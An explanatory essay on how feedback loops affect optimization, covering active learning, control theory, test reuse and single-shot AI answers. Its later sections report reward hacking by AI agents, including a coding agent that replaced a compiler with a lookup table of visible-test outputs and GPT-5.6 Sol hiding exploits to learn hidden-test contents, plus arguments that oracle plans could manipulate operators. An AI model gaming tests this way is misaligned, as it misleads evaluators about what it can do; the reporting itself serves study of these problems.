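In active learning, a small change to the problem can remove the gain entirely. Suppose the label is 1 inside some interval on the line and 0 everywhere else. If the interval contains a quarter of all examples, labeling a few at random will find one inside it, and two binary searches will then find its ends. Reaching an error rate of one in 1,000 this way takes about 25 labels.

If the interval contains only one example in 1,000, nearly every label is 0 and rules out only a thousandth of the line. The learner needs on the order of 1,000 labels, however well it chooses them, and it cannot know in advance whether the interval is this small.

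Dasgupta explains the difference with a measure called the splitting index, ρ. The learner still has to separate any two remaining hypotheses that disagree on more than a fraction ε of the examples. The index is the share of these pairs in which a good query rules out at least one hypothesis, whichever label comes back. The learner needs at least 1/ρ labels, and about *d*/ρ are enough, apart from logarithmic factors, where *d* measures how complex the set of hypotheses is. ρ is 1/2 for a threshold but only about ε for a tiny interval, so choosing the examples brings no real advantage for the interval.

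Sometimes useful queries exist but are rare. Dasgupta takes a problem in which choosing queries does not help and adds a small proportion of a second kind of example, which divides the difficult hypotheses in half. The exponential gain returns only if the learner searches a pool large enough to contain some of these examples. If one example in a million is of this kind, the learner needs a pool of about a million.

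Learners also need favourable conditions in more complicated problems, such as learning decision trees, which classify an example through a series of simple questions. In *Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees*, Soltani Moakhar, Laoaron and colleagues (2026) need two assumptions for the number of labels to grow only with a power of log(1/ε).

Extra rounds also bring little or no gain in some reinforcement-learning problems. If there are few enough states and actions to list, a batch learner with exact feedback can learn everything by querying each combination once. If a task always ends after *H* steps and values are weighted sums of *d* features, *dH* queries chosen in advance are enough. Zanette's exponential gap appears only when the task has no fixed end.

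In another version of the item-selection problem, any number of items can be selected, and an extra item may reduce the value. A random set then achieves a quarter of the best possible value on average, without any tests. *Unconstrained Submodular Maximization with Constant Adaptive Complexity* (2018) gives a method for this version in which the number of rounds does not grow with the number of items available.

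### Gwern's case for agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the online essayist Gwern argues that an AI system restricted to giving information will be less intelligent and less useful than one that can act. Gwern calls the restricted kind a tool AI, which computes an answer and leaves people to act on it, as Google Maps does when it suggests a route. Oracles face a similar restriction. An agent AI takes actions itself. In Gwern's view, its main advantage is that it can choose its own data: which parts of an input to examine, which examples to train on, which new ones to ask for and which experiments to run.

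Choosing which data to collect helps because much data is redundant. A program that has seen 99 photographs of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another photograph of a dog. Other data becomes available only after some success. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grip, because a grip takes a long sequence of accurate movements. A robot that tries its best sequence, learns from the result and tries a better one can achieve a grip.

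Gwern also points to AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go that learned to predict human moves and then became superhuman by playing against itself. But like Deep Blue, AlphaGo had the complete rules of its game, so this example is weaker evidence about real-world experiments.

The essay includes what Gwern calls a trivial proof that an agent can always match a tool. An agent can choose to only communicate, which makes it a tool, so it can perform at least as well as one, and better where acting helps. The same reasoning applies to experiments. A system that sees its results can ignore them and follow a fixed plan, so the best adaptive plan is at least as good as the best fixed one.

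This is correct for the best possible plans, but a real system has to find a good plan. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and a long enough horizon to make up for what it loses by exploring. Gwern also concedes that agents may sometimes need more data than tools do, because they have to learn how to use their extra freedom.

A small budget shows why these conditions matter. In the version of the learning-rate search with binary-digit tests, a tool with a fixed plan finds the limit in ten tests. An agent that spends two of its ten learning how the tests work has only eight left to narrow down the 1,024 settings. That leaves four candidates, so its final guess is right a quarter of the time. If the agent had a thousand similar searches ahead of it, the two practice tests would add almost nothing to the total number of tests.

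Noise also reduces the advantage. If each training run gives the wrong result 10 per cent of the time, the ten-round search finds the limit only about 35 per cent of the time, because one wrong result sends it permanently into the wrong half of the range. Running each test five times and following the majority raises the success rate to about 92 per cent and uses 50 runs, still far fewer than 1,023.

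Langford and his co-authors developed A², an algorithm that works with any form of noise and keeps the exponential saving in several settings, including thresholds. But no method can keep that saving under every kind of noise.

An agent that chooses its own experiments can also fail to collect the data that would correct its mistakes. Suppose one treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and another cures 50 per cent. An agent tries each on one patient and from then on always gives the treatment with the better record. There is a 20 per cent chance that the better treatment fails on its first patient while the worse one succeeds. The better treatment then has an observed cure rate of zero, so the agent never tries it again. A fixed trial that gives each treatment to 100 patients and picks the one with more cures makes the wrong choice only about 8 per cent of the time.

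One of Gwern's own examples suggests that a little freedom can bring most of the benefit. If people join the shorter of two randomly chosen queues instead of one at random, the longest expected wait falls sharply. Letting them compare three or more adds little. In both the learning-rate search and Zanette's hard problem, the second round brings the largest gain. In problems like these, an oracle that received one report from human experimenters before giving its final answer could gain much of what an agent gains. One report would not be enough for Balkanski and Singer's problem, because the number of rounds needed grows with the number of items.

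### Rounds per day

Gwern also argues that people slow the loop down. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, which limits the benefit of speeding up one step by the share of the total time that step takes. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, removing that person can at most double its speed.

How much automation increases the number of rounds depends on how long each experiment takes. Suppose a training run lasts 5 minutes, and a person needs another 25 minutes to notice the result, pass it on and start the next run. Each round takes half an hour, so an eight-hour working day contains 16 rounds. Software that starts each run immediately and works through the night completes 288 rounds in 24 hours, which is 18 times as many. Removing the 25-minute delay accounts for a factor of six, and working around the clock accounts for a factor of three.

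With one-hour runs, the person completes five rounds in a working day, and the software completes 24 in a full day. With a three-month pre-training run, both complete about four rounds a year, because 25 minutes is negligible compared with three months.

Medical trials can be extremely slow experiments. Perchet and colleagues consider a study that measures patients' health six months after treatment. Their policy would take 1.5 years, while UCB2, an algorithm that adapts more often, could use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years. Faster software would not shorten the six-month wait. The extra batches also don't always improve the outcome. In simulations with between 10,000 and 40,000 patients and results that followed a bell curve, the policy with five batches had lower regret than UCB2 with about 50.

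A laboratory can sometimes make up for slow rounds by running more tests in each. The ten-round learning-rate search takes five hours when a person passes on the results and 50 minutes when software does. With 31 machines, the person can use the two-round version and finish in an hour, though this takes 62 runs instead of 10. An oracle could also write a short program that carries out the whole search, so nobody has to pass on results.

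Larger batches don't help when each experiment builds on the last. A series of 300 small improvements, each tested in a 5-minute run, would take the person about 19 working days and the software 25 hours.

The person's 25 minutes may still be worthwhile if they lead to a better choice of experiment. Gwern describes how the value of human input changed in advanced chess, in which people play with the help of chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the moves to the programs but still helped by choosing among their suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

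## What each result reports, and what happens when it misleads

A four-digit combination lock has 10,000 possible codes. If it shows only whether it is open or shut, someone who doesn't know the code needs about 5,000 tries on average. As in the search for one contaminated sample, each failure rules out only one possibility, so adapting to the results doesn't help.

Now suppose a lamp lights above each correct digit. The person can try 0000, 1111 and so on up to 8888, noting which lamps light. Any digit whose lamp never lit must be a 9, so the person can open the lock by the tenth try. If the lamps also showed whether each wrong digit was too high or too low, the person could halve the range for all four digits at once, as in the learning-rate search, and would need at most four tries.

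The first lock has two possible results and the lamps have 16 possible patterns, so the maximum feedback per try rises only from one bit to four. But on the first try, the average feedback rises roughly 1,300-fold, from about 0.0015 bits to about 1.9, because the first lock will almost certainly stay shut. A pass/fail test provides a full bit only when the chance of passing is about half. On a hard problem, it provides almost no information until the system is close to a solution, while a test that scores the parts separately can guide the search from the start.

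### Keeping up with a changing system

Poor feedback only delays someone trying to open a lock, but a controller of an unstable system such as the logistic map loses control if it learns too slowly.

Suppose a quantity quadruples at every step unless a controller corrects it, and the controller's estimate places it within a one-centimetre range. After one step, the range grows to four centimetres. A sensor that sends one bit can identify the correct half, which leaves two centimetres, so the uncertainty still doubles at every step. Two bits identify the correct quarter and bring the range back to one centimetre. Random disturbances also add uncertainty at every step, so the controller needs more than two bits per step to keep the uncertainty bounded.

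Control theorists call the general result the data-rate theorem. Martins and Dahleh, in *Fundamental Limitations of Performance in the Presence of Finite Capacity Feedback*, give the condition for a linear system, one whose next state is a weighted sum of its present state and the controller's input:

bits per step > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|, summed over every growth factor with |λᵢ| > 1

Each λᵢ is the factor by which the system grows in one direction per step without correction. A system with growth factors of 4, 2 and ½ needs more than 2 + 1 = 3 bits per step. The third factor adds nothing because that part of the system shrinks by itself. Below the critical rate, no controller can stabilize the system. Tanaka, Mohajerin Esfahani and Mitter note in *LQG Control with Minimum Directed Information* (2015) that researchers have found the same critical rate under several definitions of "data rate".

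Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) prove in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* that a sensor choosing from a fixed list of messages needs exactly ⌊a⌋ + 1 of them to stabilize a quantity that grows by a factor of *a* at each step. Here ⌊a⌋ is *a* rounded down, so a quantity that quadruples needs five messages, or about 2.3 bits. A quantity that grows by a factor of less than two needs two messages, so one bit per step is enough.

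Additional messages keep the quantity closer to its target. If no disturbance is larger than *B*, a sensor that divides the range into *M* equal parts can keep the deviation below B/(1 − a/M). The table shows this bound for the quantity that quadruples.

| Messages | Bits per step | Largest deviation, as a multiple of the largest disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | No limit |
| 5 | 2.3 | 5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 |
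| 16 | 4 | 1.33 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 1 |

Most of the benefit comes just above the minimum rate. In a related result, Martins and Dahleh prove that for linear systems in general, the capacity left over after stabilization limits how well feedback can suppress disturbances.

Real disturbances may have no maximum size, and an unusually large one can push the quantity outside the range that the messages cover. The method of Kostina and colleagues uses some of its feedback to check for this. For growth factors below two, the sensor normally sends one bit indicating whether the quantity is above or below zero. At scheduled steps, the bit instead indicates whether the quantity is still within the expected range. If it isn't, the controller stops making corrections and widens the range until it finds the quantity again.

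A constant delay doesn't raise the minimum number of messages, but it makes the deviations larger. If the quantity quadruples each step, a disturbance that the controller learns about three steps late has already grown 64-fold. Unreliable messages are a more serious problem, because a wrong message can lead to a wrong correction, and the resulting error keeps growing until later messages reveal it. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* shows that when a channel cannot guarantee error-free messages, however low the rate, the chance of a large deviation can fall no faster than a power of its size. Very large deviations are then much more common than a bell curve would predict, even if the channel carries enough bits on average.

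These results are for linear systems. According to *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019), holding a nonlinear system at a point, keeping it inside a region and stabilizing it from any starting state are fundamentally different problems, so no single formula covers them all. Few research problems are linear, so a laboratory can't use the theorem to work out how many bits its experiments should return.

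### What to report after a failure

Language models also benefit from more informative results. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, generated 50 small text-adventure games, each with three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a program ran it from the start of the game. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and could write another plan, using up to four calls in total.

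In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork. The chest was already open, so the game rejected the second command. Ray and Goyal compared four ways of reporting such a failure. The first was the game's original error message, which gave the position of the rejected command and stated that it was not admissible. The second gave the command's position and text in labelled fields. The third and fourth also listed up to 12 commands that the game would accept at that point, either in prose or in labelled fields. In the spork game, the list included the exact command for taking the spork from the chest, and the model used it in its next plan and won.

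| Feedback after a failure | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Location and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in prose | 35 of 50 | 29 of 50 |
| Location, rejected command and alternatives, in labelled fields | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

The full report in labelled fields raised the success rate over the original error message by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95 per cent confidence interval 28 to 60) and 42 for Llama (28 to 56). Most of the gain came from the alternatives, which added 36 points for Qwen and 40 for Llama to a report that already gave the location and the rejected command. Prose and labelled fields worked almost equally well.

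Extra calls didn't make up for poor feedback. On a subset of 15 games with the original error message, Qwen won 4 and Llama won 2, and raising the limit from four calls to eight added no wins for either. With the full report, the same change raised Qwen's wins from 11 to 12 and Llama's from 9 to 11.

The experiment probably overstates what richer feedback would add in research, because researchers can rarely list the changes that would make a failed experiment work, whereas a text game can list every command it accepts. The models also learned the game's exact wording from the list. With the original message, 35 of Qwen's 50 games ended with an invalid command, compared with two when the report included the alternatives in prose. Both models were small and from 2024, and a stronger model might have needed less help with the wording.

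Ray and Goyal also tried 15 programming tasks, each with one visible test. Qwen's first answer passed the visible test every time, so the loop stopped without giving any feedback. One answer then failed a hidden test. More detailed error messages could not have corrected it, because the visible test had produced no error.

### How a loop wears out a test

More test cases make it less likely that a bad answer passes by luck, but this protection weakens if a system keeps using results from the same cases to choose its next attempt.

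Suppose a laboratory measures a classifier's accuracy on 10,000 randomly chosen examples. The measured accuracy will differ slightly from the true accuracy, which is the share the classifier would get right among all examples of that kind. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits the chance of a large difference:

P(error greater than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here *n* is the number of examples. With *n* = 10,000, setting the right-hand side to 5 per cent gives ε ≈ 0.014, so the laboratory can be 95 per cent confident that the measured accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the true accuracy. This holds only if the choice of classifier did not depend on the test examples.

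In a loop, the choice does depend on them, because earlier scores influence later classifiers. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to extend the guarantee by counting bits. Suppose the loop receives *k* bits of feedback in total. There are only 2ᵏ possible sequences of *k* bits, so the loop can end with at most 2ᵏ different classifiers. (If it makes random choices, imagine fixing those in advance.) Someone could, in principle, list all these classifiers before drawing the test examples, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to each one. The chance that at least one has an error greater than ε is at most the sum of the individual chances:

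P(error greater than ε) ≤ 2ᵏ × 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5 per cent again and solving for ε gives:

ε = √((ln 40 + k ln 2) / 2n)

| Bits of feedback from the test | Possible error with 10,000 examples, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 18.7 |

A single-shot answer belongs in the first row because its author has seen no test results. A loop that has received 100 bits would need about 198,000 examples for the same 1.4-point guarantee.

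Much of the increase comes from adapting each classifier to earlier results. If a laboratory fixes 100 classifiers in advance and tests them all, the same kind of calculation puts every measured accuracy within 2.0 points of its true value. If each classifier depends on the yes/no results of the earlier ones, the error in the final score after 100 results could be as large as 6.0 points.

These are upper limits, so a particular loop may do much better. But *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows that the danger is real in machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions repeatedly and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about 10,000 yes/no labels submits 100 random lists of predictions, keeps those that score above 50 per cent, and combines them by majority vote. Each list kept matches the leaderboard's labels slightly more often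 than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list should score about 52 per cent on the leaderboard, although it would still get only about half of any new labels right. The false gain grows in proportion to √(k/n), where *k* is the number of lists submitted and *n* is the number of labels.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, also called the Ladder, reduces the feedback by publishing a new score only if an entry beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score. Most submissions then reveal very little about the test, so the possible error grows only slowly as submissions accumulate. Dwork and colleagues' method, Thresholdout, checks whether results from the training data also hold on separate data. The analyst receives a one-bit confirmation if they do, and a figure with random noise added if they don't.

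Ordinary use can be much less harmful than a deliberate attack. When Blum and Hardt used the Ladder to rerun a competition with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, the ranking was almost the same as on the original leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in the original competition. They suggest that people who use a test only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are already doing roughly what the Ladder does.

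Limiting feedback also weakens a loop's search, because the bits that allow it to overfit are the same bits that guide it. Without the lamps, the ten-try lock would again need thousands of tries. Fresh data avoids this trade-off, because the bound applies when a loop keeps using the same finite set of examples. A laboratory that collects new measurements in every round can therefore report them in full without overfitting to an old test.

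### When the score measures the wrong thing

Fresh data can't help if the test measures something other than what people want. The measured number is then a proxy score, and a loop may raise it without producing the intended result. Researchers call this reward hacking and first studied it mainly in training, where a reward gradually changes a model's parameters.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, found that reward hacking can also happen within a single conversation, without any change to the model's parameters. They took 23 college application essays and had one copy of a language model revise each essay five times, guided by scores and comments from another copy. People scored the essays using the same written criteria. With GPT-3.5, the model's scores rose well above the human scores, and the human scores fell in the last round.

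A third copy, which saw one essay at a time without the earlier conversation, gave scores similar to the human ones, so the problem came from the repeated exchange and not simply from using a model as the judge. The gap was clear when the writer and the judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, but not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its essays rose towards the end. Both models are now old, but newer coding agents have a similar problem with automated tests.

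*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or an operating-system kernel. The agents could repeatedly run visible tests, most of which checked one feature at a time. Hidden tests checked whether the same features worked together, as the written specification required. Nearly every agent came close to a perfect score on the visible tests, but the hidden scores were often far lower. For Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the average gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points, depending on the search method.

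The most extreme example came from a task to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. An early attempt was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. Later in the same search, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" only looked up answers in this table, so it passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search selected it because its visible score was higher. This choice increased optimization power if the visible tests define the ranking, but reduced it if the hidden tests do, because the hidden score fell from 43 per cent to zero.

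Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agents wrote separate pieces of code that each handled one feature but could not work together. One database passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden test results as reward hacking, but part of it may reflect how hard it is to make the features work together. When they added visible tests for combinations of features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the compiler task.

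Longer searches did not reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became more severe. An earlier version of the study measured this over 100 steps on tasks to speed up small programs for graphics processors. The proxy score was the speed of the small program alone, and the intended result was faster training of a full model that used it. The gap between the proxy and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The gap could have widened even if real successes became more common, as long as proxy successes increased faster.

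Overall, 73.8 per cent of these optimizations raised the proxy without speeding up training. The figure was 46.8 per cent for a second set of tasks, such as scheduling and packing. Some of the first group may have genuinely improved a part of the model that takes too little time to affect the total. In other cases, the small program failed when Zhao and colleagues put it into the full model.

The agents also had to review their own work for signs of reward hacking. In the best setting, this reduced the rate on the graphics tasks from 78.5 to 59.1 per cent but raised it on the other tasks from 44.1 to 64.8 per cent.

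Reward hacking can also make it hard to tell how capable a model is. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model completes it half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In its standard setup, METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol more often than by any other public model it had evaluated.

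*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated those attempts. Counting them as failures, which is METR's usual rule, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The interval was so wide partly because leaving them out removed the data for several of METR's longest tasks. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

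Neither way of counting attempts that involve cheating is clearly right. Counting them as failures may underestimate the model, which might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting them as successes may credit the model with a skill it doesn't have. METR also had few tasks of the relevant length. According to The Decoder, only five of METR's 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more.

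In some attempts METR describes, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions, and these exploits revealed information about a task's hidden tests. The model used the loop to obtain feedback that the task was supposed to withhold. If it had been allowed only one final submission, it could not have used that information.

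## What a single answer can achieve

An AI system that receives no results while it works can produce a good answer in three ways. It may have learned enough in training to answer directly. It can use an internal model of the world to compare candidate answers and pick the one with the best predicted result. Or it can give people or a computer instructions for responding to whatever results they get.

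In the learning-rate search, prior knowledge makes a single answer much more likely to be right. A system that knows nothing has a 1 in 1,024 chance of naming the highest setting that works. Suppose published training runs show that this setting must be one of four neighbouring ones. A system that has learned this in training has 8 of the 10 bits it needs, so it can name the right setting a quarter of the time without running a test. Two tests would supply the other 2 bits, and it would then be right every time.

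Those 8 bits came from experiments that people had already run. In most sciences, a prior is largely a record of earlier feedback, and it helps most with questions similar to those already tested.

### Picking the best of 1,000 imagined recipes

Suppose a system imagines 1,000 training recipes, predicts the quality of each one and recommends the recipe with the highest prediction. Predicted and real quality both follow bell curves, and the correlation between them is 0.5. (A correlation of 0 would make the predictions useless, and a correlation of 1 would make them perfect.) Measuring both in standard deviations from the average, a recipe with a predicted quality of *p* has a real quality of 0.5*p* on average. For any correlation ρ, the expected gain over a random recipe is therefore:

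gain = ρ × (expected highest value among *n* draws from a bell curve)

The expected highest value has no simple exact formula, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* closely approximates it as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴ for *n* draws. For 1,000 draws this is 3.24, so the recommended recipe should be about 1.62 standard deviations better than average. Its predicted quality is twice that, so the recipe will probably turn out worse than predicted.

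A laboratory could instead test recipes drawn at random and keep the best. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) lists the expected gap between the highest and lowest of *n* draws, which is 3.258 standard deviations for 12 draws. A bell curve is symmetrical, so the highest of the 12 should be half that far above the average, or 1.63 standard deviations. Imagining 1,000 recipes is therefore about as useful as testing 12, if each test measures quality exactly.

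About one in 19 random recipes is at least 1.62 standard deviations above average, so a recipe at that level scores 4.2 bits of optimization power. A recipe 3.24 standard deviations above average, the expected quality of the actual best of 1,000 recipes, would score 10.7 bits.

| Correlation between predicted and real quality | Gain from 1,000 imagined recipes, in standard deviations | Random tests with the same gain | Gain from a million imagined recipes | Random tests with the same gain |
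|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | Fewer than 2 | 0.49 | Fewer than 2 |
| 0.3 | 0.97 | 4 | 1.46 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 1.62 | 12 | 2.43 | 82 |
| 0.7 | 2.27 | 53 | 3.41 | 1,800 |
| 0.9 | 2.92 | 340 | 4.38 | 95,000 |
| 1 | 3.24 | 1,000 | 4.87 | 1,000,000 |

At a correlation of 0.5, imagining a thousand times as many recipes raises the gain only from 1.62 to 2.43. Improving the predictions to a correlation of 0.75 would give the same gain with the original 1,000 recipes. For large *n*, the number of real tests that *n* imagined recipes can replace grows roughly as *n* to the power ρ², apart from logarithmic factors. At a correlation of 0.5, it grows roughly as the fourth root of *n*.

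More search can even make the answer worse if the internal model is flawed, just as it can with a flawed proxy score. Suppose the model predicts that one recipe in 10,000 is 6 standard deviations above average in quality when it is really only average. A search through 1,000 recipes has about a 10 per cent chance of including such a recipe, and the expected gain falls slightly, to 1.47. A search through 100,000 will almost certainly include one and recommend it, so the expected gain falls to zero.

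Internal search and real tests work well together. If the laboratory tests the system's 20 highest-ranked recipes and keeps the best, the expected gain is about 2.9 standard deviations. Testing 20 random recipes would give about 1.9, and reaching 2.9 would take nearly 300 random tests. The system still answers only once, without seeing any results, but people use one round of feedback to choose from its list.

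### Antibodies designed in one round

Drug researchers now use AI in much this way. An antibody is a protein that binds to a particular target, such as part of a virus, and designing one from scratch used to require screening thousands to millions of candidates in a laboratory. In *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate*, the Chai Discovery Team (2025) asked its Chai-2 model to design up to 20 antibodies or nanobodies (smaller relatives of antibodies) for each of 52 targets, or at most 1,040 designs in total. The team reports a hit rate of 16 per cent, over 100 times higher than that of previous computational methods. Designing and testing the proteins took less than two weeks.

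Chai Discovery, which developed Chai-2, reported a hit rate "close to 20%" in its press release and said that earlier techniques consistently stayed below 0.1 per cent. At 0.1 per cent, a set of 20 designs has a 2 per cent chance of containing a hit. With Chai-2, almost half of the targets had at least one hit.

If every design had an independent 16 per cent chance of success, a set of 20 would contain a hit 97 per cent of the time. The actual share of targets with a hit is much lower, so the failures must cluster. Chai-2 produces several good designs for some targets and none for others. The bell-curve calculation leaves out errors of this kind, which affect every candidate at once. More designs from the same model may help little with the failed targets, while a laboratory result that shows why the first 20 failed could help a great deal.

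The company that built the model reported all of these figures, and a hit is only an early step towards a drug. But the figures are good evidence that, at least for some targets, one answer followed by one round of tests can now solve a problem that used to require large-scale screening.

### Aptamers that needed more rounds

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (Cutts, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where stopping after one round of design and testing would have lost most of the benefit. Aptamers are short DNA strands that fold into shapes that can bind proteins. The researchers, most of them at Google, asked AI agents to design aptamers for thrombin, a blood-clotting enzyme, and myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle. The agents designed about 1,000 candidates per round and used the lab results to plan the next round. Each round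 took about ten days.

| Target | Hits among new designs, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26.0%) | 131 of 311 (42.1%) |
| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10.2%) | 9 of 244 (3.7%) | 184 of 549 (33.5%) |

All the thrombin designs in the first round failed because the ends of each aptamer stuck to the designed part in the middle and spoiled its shape. These ends were primers, standard pieces of DNA that the laboratory needed to copy the aptamer. In the second round, the agents added matching stretches of DNA that paired up and held the shape together.

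The agents found 20 myoglobin binders in one round, but their first response to feedback lowered the hit rate. They continued to favour G-quadruplexes, compact four-stranded folds that had seemed to bind well. Tests against other proteins then showed that 72 of the 89 binders in the second round were not specific to their target. An agent analysed the data and found that 97 per cent of these were G-quadruplexes, which stick to many proteins. In the third round the agents used other folds for most of the myoglobin designs, and those folds produced 180 of the 184 hits.

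The rise from the first round overstates the value of feedback because the researchers also changed the AI system. A general system for generating ideas produced the first designs, and specialised agents with more tools produced the rest. Folding software can flag designs that the primers would spoil, so better tools might have prevented the thrombin failure without laboratory results. The improvement between the second and third rounds is better evidence. But the experiment had no comparison group of agents that designed a third batch without seeing the results, so some of that improvement may also have another cause.

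Cutts and colleagues also tested whether existing software could have identified the binders without laboratory experiments. They applied 12 measures from nine tools to 1,441 sequences from the third myoglobin round, of which 292 were hits. They scored each measure by how often it ranked a randomly chosen hit above a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing would score 50 per cent. Ten of the measures scored between 36 and 52 per cent. The other two scored 73 and 76 per cent. They measured how stably and cleanly the DNA folds and used no information about the target protein.

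Under the bell-curve assumptions above, a predictor with a correlation of 0.5 would score about 75 per cent on this test. The two best measures are roughly as good as the predictor in the worked example, and the other ten would make a search through imagined aptamers almost worthless. Cutts and colleagues attribute the poor aptamer predictions to a shortage of structural data, and add that protein predictors also do poorly on flexible antibody loops and unfamiliar targets. Chai-2's results suggest that a good enough model can overcome this difficulty for some antibody targets, but a model answering a question about aptamers has a much weaker prior.

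### An answer that runs its own loop

A system with a weak prior can still give a useful single answer if it knows how to search. Asked for the highest learning rate that works, an oracle could reply with this program:

```
low = 0
high = 1023
while low < high:
    middle = (low + high + 1) // 2
    if training_succeeds(middle):
        low = middle
    else:
        high = middle - 1
print(low)
```

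The program carries out the ten-round search, halving the remaining range with each test. The oracle never sees a result, so its answer is still single-shot, but whoever runs the program gets the benefit of all ten rounds. The feedback loop now runs on the laboratory's computer instead of through the oracle. Gwern's argument that agents gain by choosing their own data applies to this program because it uses each result to decide what to test next.

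The program also shows how output bandwidth can replace knowledge. An oracle that names the right setting directly outputs only 10 bits, but it must already have 10 bits of information about where the limit is. The program takes well over 1,000 bits to write, and writing it requires knowing only that settings above the limit fail and settings below it work. Evaluators who looked only at the oracle's answer would find nothing in it about the right learning rate, yet running the program produces a 10-bit result.

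A fixed program can respond only to results that its author planned for. If a training run stops because a file is missing, a program that counts every failed run as a collapse will discard the wrong half of the settings. A simple aptamer-design program that made more designs like the ones with the most hits would have had nothing to copy after the first thrombin round, and it might have made even more G-quadruplexes after the first myoglobin round. The agents recovered because they could look for the cause of a failure that nobody had listed in advance.

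Writing out a response to every possible result soon becomes impossible. If a chess opponent has about 30 legal moves each turn, a plan that covers every sequence of ten replies needs some 590 trillion branches. A commenter on *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong essay, suggested that an oracle asked how to beat a grandmaster would give a shorter plan, which is to make an opening move, look at the board and ask for another plan. The oracle would then be part of the loop, playing a whole game through a series of single answers.

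People who want to keep an oracle out of the loop therefore have to consider what it advises them to do. They can read a nine-line search program before running it and see everything it might try. A long program is harder to check. If the program sends each result to a language model and runs whatever the model suggests, they have built an AI agent, even though they only followed an oracle's advice.

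### The danger of searching for plans

In written discussions with the AI researcher Richard Ngo in 2021, Yudkowsky argued that a system can be dangerous even if it only writes plans. He defined the danger as a strong search for actions that lead to particular outcomes. Ngo had suggested that a system might write plans for people to look at instead of carrying them out itself. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't change what the plans would do. If a superintelligent system designs molecular machines, he saw no obvious difference in safety between sending the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory and having people retype them into an email.

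Yudkowsky argued that the danger of a plan depends on how hard it is to find. A one-line program that prints "go save the world" is safe but useless. A plan that would work has to account for countless details about the world, including how people will react. Ngo asked whether training could make a system spend 99 per cent of its effort on the task and only 1 per cent on manipulating the people who would carry out the plan. Yudkowsky thought even 1 per cent would be lethal in a system capable of such work, because it would be enough to complete a plan for killing its operators.

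He did accept that some restrictions would help. A planner that considered only hypothetical situations would be noticeably less dangerous, although a user could make it dangerous by describing the real world to it. An AI that analysed scientific data without having influenced how people collected it might also be less dangerous than one that did active science, because choosing experiments requires a system to plan and to search for actions whose results would distinguish between hypotheses. But he believed that humanity's survival depended on stopping other people from building dangerous AI, and he didn't think an AI limited to analysing existing data could do anything powerful enough to achieve that.

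*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* paraphrases a conversation with Wentworth that applies the same argument to an oracle. If every possible plan for curing cancer were ranked by how likely it is to work, many of the best plans would acquire money, equipment or influence, because these help with almost any goal. Describing everything people value takes far more bits than describing how to acquire these things, so most effective plans would fail to protect something people value. An oracle with no goals of its own could therefore recommend something terrible just by reporting the top of the ranking.

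People could read each plan and refuse the harmful ones, but they would have to recognise the harm. They might also have to read a huge number of plans. If only one effective plan in a million were acceptable, they would have to read about a million on average to find an acceptable one.

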